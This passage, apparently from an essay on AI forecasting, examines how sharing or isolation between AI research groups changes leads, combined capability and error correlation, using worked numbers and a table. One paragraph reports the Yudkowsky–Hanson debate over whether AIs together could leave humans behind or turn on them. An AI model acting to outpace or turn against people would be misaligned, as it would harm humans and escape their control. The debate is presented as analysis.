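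The advantage of combining groups grows with the number of steps in a job. If a job has ten steps and each group is good at a different five, either group alone finishes about once in 5,300 attempts, while together they finish 35% of the time. But the advantage depends on the groups having different strengths. If both were good at design and bad at manufacturing, they would still finish a two-step job only 18% of the time after dividing the steps between them. The leading models of 2026 had broadly similar profiles, so a company that combined two of them could expect a smaller gain. Groups that had been apart for decades might have more to offer each other, although they would find it harder to connect their systems.

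No index that gives each system one number can represent this gain. Both systems average 55% over the two steps, so an index with equal weights would give them the same score. Two copies of group 1's system would also get that score each, but they cannot reach 81% by dividing the work.

### The leader's advantage and the world's total

Isolation can increase one group's lead while reducing what all the groups could achieve. Suppose each of Hanson's imaginary insights doubles a system's effectiveness, and that group 1 has found 12 and group 2 has found 8. The table shows how effective each group's system is relative to one with no insights.

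| Overlap | Group 1, isolated | Group 2, isolated | Both, if they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 insights are different | 4,096 | 256 | 1,048,576 |
| Group 1 already has all of group 2's | 4,096 | 256 | 4,096 |

In isolation, group 1 is 16 times as effective as group 2, and sharing removes that lead. If the two groups' insights are all different, sharing also makes group 1 256 times as effective as before. If group 1 already has all of group 2's insights, it gains nothing. Government and academic cryptographers mostly found the same public-key methods, which is closer to the second case. Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different fields, so they had more to learn from each other.

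Anyone forecasting the leader's advantage therefore has to make an assumption about sharing. If they extend today's lag of several months, they are assuming that followers will keep reading papers, downloading models and watching what leaders release. If all of this stopped, the groups would still have the same earlier knowledge, so the gap might change little at first. Later, different groups could lead at different kinds of work, and no group would know for certain whether it was ahead.

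Forecasts of the world's total AI capability also depend on whether research groups share their work. The forecast "AI will be able to develop drugs by 2035" could be true if two groups work together, even if no group could do it alone. The most capable single system therefore gives only a minimum for what the world could do. Adding up the systems' scores doesn't give the total either, because the total depends on whether their strengths complement each other.

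A small gap between AI projects also doesn't imply a small gap between AI and people. Yudkowsky argued at the end of his exchange with Hanson that even if trade kept any one AI from getting far ahead of the others, AIs together could still leave people behind, because humans can't adopt improvements to software. Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by turning on humans. A forecast that sharing will keep AI companies close together doesn't settle that disagreement.

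One argument for some isolation is that groups using the same methods and data tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found when they compared language models. Suppose two systems check new drugs for safety, and each wrongly approves 10% of the harmful ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful drugs pass both checks, but if their mistakes are identical, 10% do. Two groups that had worked apart might be better at catching each other's errors, provided they resumed contact before a drug needed checking.
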